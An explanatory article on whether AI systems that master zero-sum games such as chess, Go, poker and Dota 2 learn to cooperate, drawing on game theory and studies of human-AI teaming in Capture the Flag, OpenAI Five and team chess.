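# Do AI systems that master adversarial games cooperate or behave morally?

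## What do game-playing AI systems learn, and what could carry over?

Computer programs have played board games since the 1950s, and since 1997 they have beaten the best human players at one competitive game after another. In almost all of these games, one side can gain only what the other loses. People also want AI systems to help a partner, or to compromise when interests differ. They may guess from a system's victories that it would be a brilliant colleague in those situations, or a ruthless one. Whether such guesses are justified depends on what a system learns when it learns to win.

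IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). At the end of that year DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In 2019 programs reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II and superhuman level in another, Dota 2. In 2022 a program reached the top level in the board game Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online war game that came first in ten weekly standings in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

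### Three kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, sorts situations by how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or a ten-dollar bet between two friends, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, so their interests fully coincide. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are in nearly this situation. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of two friends who both want to meet but prefer slightly different places.

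According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, virtually all interactions between people are mixed-motive, including those in families and workplaces. AI's famous victories were in other kinds of games. Dota 2 is a partial exception because its players can form teams whose members win or lose together, although the contest between teams is zero-sum.

### How AlphaZero learns

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and almost nothing else. It had no human games to learn from and no table of piece values. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried moves, received a reward, and adjusted its internal settings to collect more reward.

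The system is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The network takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result. The probabilities serve as a first guess at which moves to examine. The forecast is an expected score from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), with a draw counting as 0, so it is not strictly the chance of winning.

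A tree search then improves on the first guess. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which plays forward from the current position through possible moves and replies. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good forecasts so far, and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The number of times the program visited each move then determines a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it is based on looking ahead.

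The program plays both sides in this way, a procedure that researchers call self-play, until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes the network's numbers so as to shrink this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast v missed the actual result. The middle term is large when the network's guesses differ from the outcome of the search, so shrinking it teaches the network to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term keeps the adjustable numbers θ from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games, and its better guesses improve the search, which in turn provides better targets. In chess, training lasted nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours, and lost none of the games in a 100-game match against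 it.

Other systems omit some of these components. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent by plain self-play without tree search, giving +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. In both cases the final result is the only reward.

### No move for helping anyone

AlphaZero's chess network outputs probabilities over 4,672 possible moves, each defined by the square a piece starts from and the way it moves. None of these actions consists of helping someone. The network's input is the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions, the castling rights and a few counters. The opponent's result counts only as the program's own score with the sign reversed, which is all a two-player zero-sum game needs, by the minimax theorem. The program has no model of anyone's welfare. It would also be a mistake to call it ruthless, because it never had a kinder option to reject.

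Each AlphaZero network can play only the game it was trained on. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of three games. The chess instance takes as input an 8 by 8 grid with 119 layers of information, so it cannot process a shogi position, which has a 9 by 9 grid and 362 layers. The three instances share a training method, which was an achievement in itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, whereas earlier champions had relied on methods specific to one game.

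The Generals.io agent has a similar limit, which is more relevant to the question of cooperation. Straka and colleagues trained it only for duels and left team play to future work, although the game has a two-against-two mode with nearly the same rules and the simulator they released supports it. The agent beat the best human duellists, but there is no record of how it plays with an ally.

### Where the recipe fails: the case of Nim

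The training method that worked for chess, shogi and Go does not work for every two-player game. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found an exception in Nim, a children's game. (The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, as Queen Mary University of London announced in March in *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026).) In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number of counters per turn, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

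Nim has a complete and simple solution, which is to write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Each column contains two ones, so the player about to move is in a losing position.

Zhou and Riis wrote their own AlphaZero-style program and trained new networks on Nim boards of five, six and seven heaps, the smallest with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. They checked how often the network could tell a winning position from a losing one. With five heaps, it was right 90% of the time by the end of training. With six heaps, it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven, around 50%, which is no better than chance. Its choice of moves on the largest board was also close to random. The size of the game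 doesn't explain these results, since seven-heap Nim has 645,120 positions and chess has about 10⁴⁷.

According to Zhou and Riis, Nim is hard for a network to learn because its solution depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. Half of a chess board still gives a hint about who is ahead, but a Nim position with one heap hidden gives none. A network that learns by picking up partial clues therefore has nothing to start from. Early self-play makes this worse because it labels positions as won or lost based on games in which both players blunder.

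Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can win by steering the game into familiar positions. They found signs of this gap between winning and expertise in chess too. Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's principles, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions.

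The Nim result is limited evidence because the experiment tested the training method, not a trained chess network moved to Nim, and used a network that was small by DeepMind's standards. There may also be ways around the failure. In *NIM*, a demonstration by Riis from Queen Mary University of London, a network that sees the previous position as well as the current one can learn a rule for restoring the balance. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tried a version of this in Chomp, where players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and the one who must take the poisoned corner loses. It did not help. On a 10 by 11 board, standard AlphaZero training chose a perfect move 47% of the time, compared with 46% for a network that also saw recent positions. Extra training on answers from an exact solver brought the figure to 100%, but this is only possible for games that someone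 has already solved.

Nim and chess are very similar strategically, since each has two players, nothing hidden, and one winner. If self-play can succeed at chess and fail at Nim, its success at chess is only weak evidence that it would work with a partner, and no evidence that it would fail. The result depends on the structure of each new task, and most tasks outside games lack the perfect simulation that self-play relies on. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

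### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots, now play games too. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle run a public platform where these models play chess against each other. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that the platform was adding poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and persuasion. *MindGames* (2026) describes another arena, with games that require players to work out what others believe.

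The models can play chess, but it is harder to establish how well they play. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Kaggle's table, well above the previous Gemini generation, according to a Google post on DEV Community. But even the top-rated language models may be much weaker than a chess engine. A Princeton model named Queen illustrates how large the gap could be. Queen combines a small language model with a board-reading network from Leela Chess Zero and is rated 2697, which is grandmaster strength. Without the chess network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). Queen has only 4 billion parameters, so the 514 rating does not show how well the largest current models play.

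The evidence for poker is even weaker. *AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, summarises a week-long cash tournament among nine models, in which OpenAI's o3 turned $100,000 into $136,691 over 3,799 hands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished about $3,000 behind, a gap that luck could easily produce. The models played only one another, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the result does not show how any current model compares with the professionals whom Libratus beat.

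*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) offers a more recent comparison, though of a different skill. It gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. The time limit partly explains the low win rate.

For the question of cooperation, how well a system plays matters less than whether it can also act outside the game. A chess engine can only be observed playing chess, but a language model that bluffs at poker can also divide a sum of money, advise a customer or run a small shop. Anthropic's Claude ran one in an office experiment. Researchers can therefore compare how a model behaves inside and outside a game.

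### Capability, disposition and the candidates for transfer

Such comparisons need to distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, from disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has several options. The two vary separately, since a skilled negotiator can use the same skill to extract concessions from the other side or to find a deal that suits both. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes current language models as "very accommodating and not very strategic". The first part of that description is about disposition and the second is about capability, and further training could change either one without the other.

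Transfer is a change in performance or conduct on one task caused by training on another. The claim that success at games will transfer can mean at least four different things.

The trained system might carry over to a new task with its learned numbers unchanged. Language models are routinely reused this way, since the same numbers serve for every task, but a chess network can't be, because its board doesn't match those of other games.

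The training method might carry over to cooperative tasks, as AlphaZero's did to shogi but not to Nim. Self-play with a shared reward could produce excellent teammates. That would show what self-play can do, but it would not make a network already trained to play chess any more cooperative.

Reasoning skills, such as looking several steps ahead or working out what another player knows, might carry over. This is most plausible for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Some researchers now train language models by self-play in the hope that such skills will carry over. These skills are as useful for swindling people as for working with them.

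Last, a disposition to cooperate or to take advantage of others might carry over. Winning at chess cannot reveal such a disposition. It can only be seen when the system could do either and understands the situation well enough for its choice to be evidence. If the system doesn't understand the situation, its mistakes can be mistaken for a disposition. For example, a network that hands its opponent a win at seven-heap Nim does so because it plays badly, not because it is generous.

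## Why does winning a two-player game require no cooperation?

AlphaZero can treat an opponent's result as its own score reversed because of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers games with two players, a finite number of strategies, and payoffs that add up to zero. No similar theorem holds for games in which the players could help each other.

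### The minimax theorem

A small betting game shows how the theorem works. Ann and Bob each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same time. Bob pays Ann $3 if both coins show heads and $1 if both show tails. Ann pays Bob $2 if the coins differ. The game looks fair, since Ann's two possible wins add up to $4 and so do Bob's.

Suppose Ann shows heads with probability p. If Bob shows heads, her average result is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2. If he shows tails, it is −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p. She can't know which he will choose, so she picks p to make the worse of these two results as good as possible. That happens when they are equal, at p = 3/8, where both are −1/8. Ann can therefore limit her average loss to 12.5 cents a round, whatever Bob does. A similar calculation for Bob shows that if he shows heads 3/8 of the time, Ann loses 12.5 cents a round on average, whatever she does.

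Von Neumann proved that the two limits always coincide. With x for Ann's strategy, y for Bob's and u for Ann's average payoff:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

The left expression is the most Ann can guarantee herself, whatever Bob does. The middle expression is the lowest result Bob can hold her to, and v is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves these limits is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own strategy.

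Ann could announce her probability of 3/8 in advance and the guarantee would still hold. She doesn't need to know what Bob wants or how clever he is. In chess, where both players see the whole board and move in turn, the best strategies don't require randomness. If both sides play their best, the result is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, although nobody knows which.

The guarantee limits a player's losses but doesn't maximize her winnings against a weak opponent. If Bob showed heads every time, Ann could win $3 a round by doing the same, but her 3/8 mixture would still lose 12.5 cents a round on average. To profit from Bob's habit, she would have to study his play, but she wouldn't need his help.

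Some two-player zero-sum games have several equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on which one to play. Suppose Ann has learned her half of one equilibrium and Bob his half of another. Her strategy guarantees her at least v, the value of the game, and his holds her to at most v, so she gets exactly v and neither can do better by switching strategies. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest that such convenient properties may explain why two-player zero-sum games attracted so much research. They add that linear programming, a standard technique, can compute the solutions efficiently.

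### Why self-play is enough in principle

Self-play provides the kind of opponent the theorem requires. A copy rewarded for beating the program learns to exploit its weaknesses, and training then removes them. Once a copy has no better reply available, neither does any other opponent, because they all have the same moves to choose from.

Naive self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm called hedge, which at each step gives an action more weight the better that action would have done on average so far. The current strategy may still keep shifting, but in a two-player zero-sum game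 the average of all the strategies approaches an equilibrium.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. In practice it can fall short, as the networks that failed at Nim show.

### When a partner makes a mistake

A program that has trained only with copies of itself will meet people who play differently. Whether this matters depends on the type of game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In each, the program chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

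In the zero-sum tree, the program assumes that the human will choose whatever is worst for the program. The program goes right, expecting the human to go left and leave it with 3 points. The human instead goes right by mistake, and the program gets 7.

In the common-payoff tree, the program assumes that the human will choose whatever is best for both. It goes left because the human can then go right, which would give both a score of 8. But the human goes left by mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

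The program makes both plans on the assumption that the human will play perfectly. The planned score is therefore the minimum the program can get in the zero-sum game, where the human's mistakes can only raise its score, but the maximum in the common-payoff game, where they can only lower it. Carroll and colleagues inferred that self-play would prepare programs much less well for partners than for opponents, and then tested this in a cooking game.

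A program could instead plan for the worst case with partners too, but this caution can leave both partners worse off. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Dafoe and colleagues give each hunter 1 point if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and anyone who goes for a hare gets 0. A worst-case planner always chooses the hare because it guarantees 0. Two such planners never catch a stag, although that would be the best result for both.

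A hunter deciding whether to go for the stag has to estimate how likely the other is to do the same. If that probability is q, going for the stag is worth q − 1.2(1 − q) on average, which is above 0 only when q is greater than 6/11, or about 55%. Ann never had to make such an estimate about Bob. Talking beforehand can help the hunters, because one who says "stag" and is believed does best by going for it.

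### Two right answers that do not fit together

Even a partner who never makes mistakes can be a poor match. Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and score 1 each. Otherwise they collide and score 0.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

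Both players keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another. A program that trains by self-play in this corridor may settle on left. It then gets a perfect score with copies of itself, so more training cannot improve it. Another program, trained the same way, may settle on right and score just as well. If the two meet, they collide every time. Two untrained players who chose sides by tossing coins would do better, because they would pass each other half the time.

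Left and right are conventions here, meaning equally workable ways to coordinate that succeed only if the partner uses the same one. In a zero-sum game, Ann could play her strategy from one equilibrium while Bob plays his from another, and neither would lose anything by it. If they did this in the corridor, they would get the worst possible score.

Most joint tasks involve many choices of this kind. Ten independent choices between left and right allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conventions, so two programs that each picked one at random would agree on all ten about once in a thousand pairings. Some conventions are also hard for an outsider to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention programs trained on Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other hints. The programs came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

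Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play can't guarantee good results with human partners, even with infinite computing power and memory, because there may be countless ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. For example, they say a program that learned from scratch to communicate with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

In the corridor, two people who share a language can avoid a collision with one sentence. Coordination is harder when the players prefer different conventions, like the two friends choosing a meeting place, because each has a reason to hold out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example, arguing that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle on the same one of several acceptable compromises.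 This doesn't show how often such failures would happen, since habit, history or an obvious meeting place may lead both sides to the same answer.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the corridor, nobody gains from a collision. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, your score comes first in each pair:

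| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. When both players reason this way, they score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so a program trained perfectly by self-play on single rounds would defect, and its training would have worked as intended.

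Dafoe and colleagues point out that better understanding or communication can't help here, because both players already know everything about the game and neither has a reason to keep a promise. It would help if one player could make a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player would then get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so would cooperate.

#### If the game may continue

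Repetition can take the place of a binding commitment. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the players will meet again. One of them uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The other player can expect the following totals:

- by always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- by defecting from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

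Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. This gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is how much more a player gets by defecting once against a cooperator than by cooperating. The denominator is the payoff from that defection minus the punishment payoff of 1. If another round is 90% likely, cooperating brings an expected 30 points and defecting 14. If it is 25% likely, cooperating brings 4 and defecting about 5.3.

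Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so a player who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating again. But this forgiveness makes defection more tempting, because a player could alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is stable only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3.

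#### If both players know the last round

The result changes if both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so both defect in it. Their behaviour in round nine can't affect round ten, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it leaves each player with 10 points in total, when steady cooperation would have earned each of them 30.

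People don't always behave this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had an economist and a mathematician play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. The logic also requires each player to know which round is the last, to know that the other knows it, and so on. Dafoe and colleagues explain that if this chain has fewer steps than the game has rounds, the reasoning does not reach back to the first round. Skill at working out what others know can therefore undermine cooperation as well as support it.

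#### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and constant defection are both equilibria when another round is likely enough, and there are many more. Game theorists in the 1950s knew a general result about such equilibria that nobody had published, so it became known as the folk theorem. In its usual form, if players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium, provided that some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them and each player receives more than the minimum the others could hold them to. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

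Mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, meets both conditions, but so does a much less friendly arrangement in which Ann cooperates in every round and Bob only in every other round. Ann averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 points and Bob averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Ann accepts this because Bob will respond to any refusal by defecting forever, which would leave her with an average of 1.

Optimal play therefore does not determine how an agent behaves in this repeated game. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy may be a fair partner, exploit others, be exploited or never cooperate. Which of these it does depends on what it has learned to expect from others, which in turn depends on its training partners and history. In chess, by contrast, any two perfect players will reach the same score, which is the value of the game.

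Zero-sum skill is useful in repeated games. Holding another player to their minimum score is itself a zero-sum problem, and an agent that is good at it can credibly threaten punishment. Those threats could support either equal cooperation or Bob's arrangement with Ann.

### Why pure conflict leaves nothing to negotiate

Bob's arrangement with Ann depends on a threat and a trade agreement depends on promises, but neither threats nor promises work in a two-player zero-sum game. Dafoe and colleagues describe such pure conflict as the only situation in which cooperation is impossible. They add that the players have no incentive to communicate, because any message one player wants to send is one the other is better off not hearing.

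The same logic rules out bargains. Imagine a chess player who offers to spare the opponent's queen in exchange for similar treatment. The opponent should accept only if the deal improves their chances, but then it reduces the chances of the player who offered it, who should have kept quiet. A threat fails for a similar reason. It works by giving the other side a way out that both prefer to seeing the threat carried out, and in a zero-sum game no outcome is better for both. (Chess players do talk of threatening a piece, but they mean that they are about to take it.)

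In a mixed-motive game, a commitment can decide the outcome. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Both get 1 if both swerve, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other must choose between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, and so swerves. The commitment prevents a crash, but it also forces the other driver to accept the smaller payoff. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skills that make promises believable tend to make threats believable too. A program that has only played chess has had no occasion to learn to make either.

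Pure conflict is also unusual. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two choices each. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interests. This count does not measure how often each game occurs in life. Still, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, because pure conflict is rare in the real world, improving zero-sum skill is unlikely to be the most promising route to mutually beneficial outcomes. Even chess stops being pure conflict in a tournament, where a quick draw may suit both players.

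Researchers have studied pure conflict more than its rarity would suggest. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics. This is a rough measure, and it dates from 2020. Some of the work on conflict has also been useful for cooperation. Researchers developed a technique called counterfactual regret minimization for poker programs, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games, so part of a training method carried over, but not the poker programs themselves.

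### Three players, or two teams

Winning is most clearly separate from cooperating when a game has exactly two players, because with three, two can gain by teaming up. Suppose three people each put $4 into a pot, and any two who agree on a split can take all $12. The game is zero-sum. If two players share the pot equally, they gain $2 each and the third loses $4. No strategy protects a player from being left out, because the other two can always agree on a split without them. The excluded player can also offer one of the winners $7 and keep $5, which leaves both better off. Whatever split two players agree on, the third can offer one of them a better deal.

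Negotiation becomes useful when a third player joins, even though the payoffs still add up to zero. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) study alliances in such games. They observe that two-player research usually seeks a strategy that no opponent can exploit, a goal that captures the intricacies of chess and Go but not cooperation with other players. The seven-player board game Diplomacy depends heavily on alliances.

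Self-play can still succeed with more than two players, though success is not guaranteed. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it succeeded in six-player poker, which they describe as highly adversarial. Poker rules forbid collusion, so players have little scope to form the alliances that would cause trouble for self-play.

A program that wins at a team game such as Dota 2 has learned to cooperate in a limited sense, since its five characters must work together against the other side. But Bakhtin and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, because the program's teammates share all their information. Five copies that trained together share the same conventions and act much like one player controlling all five characters. If a person replaces one of the copies, that person hasn't learned the conventions, and the minimax guarantee no longer applies to the team.

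## Does a superhuman player make a good teammate?

A program trained through self-play may play well with a human partner, though self-play doesn't guarantee it. In team video games, DeepMind and OpenAI each put people on teams with programs that had trained only alongside other programs, and in both cases the people spoke well of their program teammates.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the other team's flag and carrying it home while their own flag is safe. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

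In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents at the same time on two-against-two games in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent saw only what a player would see on the screen, and the maps changed from game to game. Each agent played about 450,000 games, with teammates and opponents drawn from the other 29. It received rewards for events such as capturing a flag, and the training process adjusted the size of these rewards so that the agent's team won more often.

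The researchers then held a tournament with 40 people who had played similar games. After two warm-up games, each person played seven games in randomly mixed teams, on maps that were new to everyone. The researchers did not tell the players whether a teammate was a person or an agent, and did not let them communicate. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, though *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) does not give the scores.

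The players did not know who their teammates were, so prejudice for or against machines is unlikely to explain the rating. But they were also banned from communicating, which is how people usually coordinate. Talking made a large difference in a separate test, in which two professional games testers played against a pair of agents. On one fixed map, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice, by working out the agents' favourite routes and telling each other how to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

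The most direct evidence about mixed teams is a single figure, the 5% chance that a person paired with an agent had of beating two agents. No team of two people beat them. Jaderberg and colleagues took these results as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But two equal teams would each win about half their games, so replacing one agent with a person cut the team's chance of winning from about 50% to 5%. The person may have been a weaker player, or the two may have worked badly together.

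The skill ratings can't show whether a superhuman player makes a good teammate, because the researchers assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. Under that assumption, a pair rated 1,000 and 1,600 is exactly as good as two players rated 1,300, however well either pair works together.

Another test, a common-payoff game called fetch, removed the opponents and had two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they could. Agents trained only on the competitive game collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents of the same design trained on fetch. The game's scripted bots collected 14, and agents trained by self-play with Quake's standard points as rewards collected 9. Much of what the best agents had learned in competition was therefore useful in a shared task. However, each agent's partner was a copy of itself, and navigating a maze quickly would raise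 the score even if the two ignored each other.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, had less varied partners in training, since copies of one network controlled all the characters on its team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the latest version played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

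At the same event, OpenAI presented a match between two mixed teams. Each had two people and, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, three bots. OpenAI (2019) had expected such a match to require dedicated training, and was surprised at how well it worked without any. It described the result as a "rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". Testers said they felt supported and had fun. But a mixed team was bound to win, so the match could not show whether the bots were better or worse teammates than people would have been.

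One of the players, Sheever, said that a bot playing the hero Viper "gave his life for me" and believed in her. The training rewards suggest a simpler explanation. OpenAI Five had a setting called "team spirit", which, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), balanced each hero's own reward against the team's average. With τ for the weight on the team, this amounts to:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

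When τ is 1, each hero's reward is the team's average, so a hero's death is worthwhile whenever the team gains more from it than it loses. A network trained on such rewards can learn to sacrifice a hero without caring about the person it saves. Sheever said that she didn't know what she was doing, but that the bot trusted that she did.

OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduced a tally of 7,215 wins and 42 losses in competitive games. The tally also lists 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times as many, but not their wins or losses. Even a win rate would not show how good a teammate the system was without a comparison, such as the same people playing with human teammates of known skill. The cooperative games show that mixed teams were popular and playable, but not how much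 weaker a team became when people replaced some of the system's copies.

### Individual skill or coordination?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that mixed teams had performed well in both games, but objected that the advantage might come from the AI system's individual ability rather than from coordination with people. A professional striker who never passed the ball would still improve most amateur football teams.

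The Capture the Flag agents had individual advantages over people. They tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing one, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48%. Those advantages don't fully explain the agents' wins. Jaderberg and colleagues trained other agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did but did more with the flags. That might reflect better teamwork or a better sense of where to go, which is another individual skill.

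There is some evidence that the agents took their teammates into account. One unit in an agent's network was active only when its teammate was holding the flag. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped. Jaderberg and colleagues interpreted this as a shift towards dividing up the work. But the agents developed these habits while playing with other agents, and dividing up the work with a person requires the person to do the rest of it.

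A clearer test would compare a more skilled partner with one that fits the team better. If the team did better with the less skilled partner, individual skill could not be the reason.

### Chess with a weak partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) ran this kind of test in chess. The strong engine was a small version of Leela, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia 1100, one of a family of engines trained on tens of millions of human games to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make. The Maia engines play the predicted move without searching ahead. Maia 1100 imitates players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about 20% of its users.

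The experiments used two team versions of chess. In tag team, a fair coin flip before each move determines which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult. In hand and brain, the stronger partner is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker partner is the hand and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

In both versions, an engine is at a disadvantage if it chooses moves as though everyone plays as well as it does. Leela may start an attack that works only if an exact move follows, and then a coin flip gives Maia the next turn. Human experts adjust for this. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks a slightly worse move that suits his partner better.

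Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the partner into account:

- The tree agent is Maia with a tree search added. It looks ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it plans for a game among players like Maia.
- The look-ahead agent (which they call the expector) has models of the other players, and uses a strong engine to estimate its chance of winning.
- The attuned agent is Leela with further training on games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

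In tag team, the look-ahead agent considers the two turns after its own move. Either opponent may take the first and either partner the second, which gives four equally likely combinations. The agent estimates the likely outcome of each and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. Suppose a brilliant move gives the team an 80% chance if the strong partner takes the team's next turn but 40% if Maia does, while a plainer move gives 70% and 60%. The agent chooses the plainer move because it averages 65%, compared with 60% for the brilliant one. In hand and brain, the agent averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.

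Each of these engines teamed up with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and another Maia 1100. Each also played Leela one-on-one at ordinary chess. The scores below are win-shares, which are wins plus half of draws, divided by the number of games. Equal sides would each score 50%. The number of games ranged from 1,000 to 10,000.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
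|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
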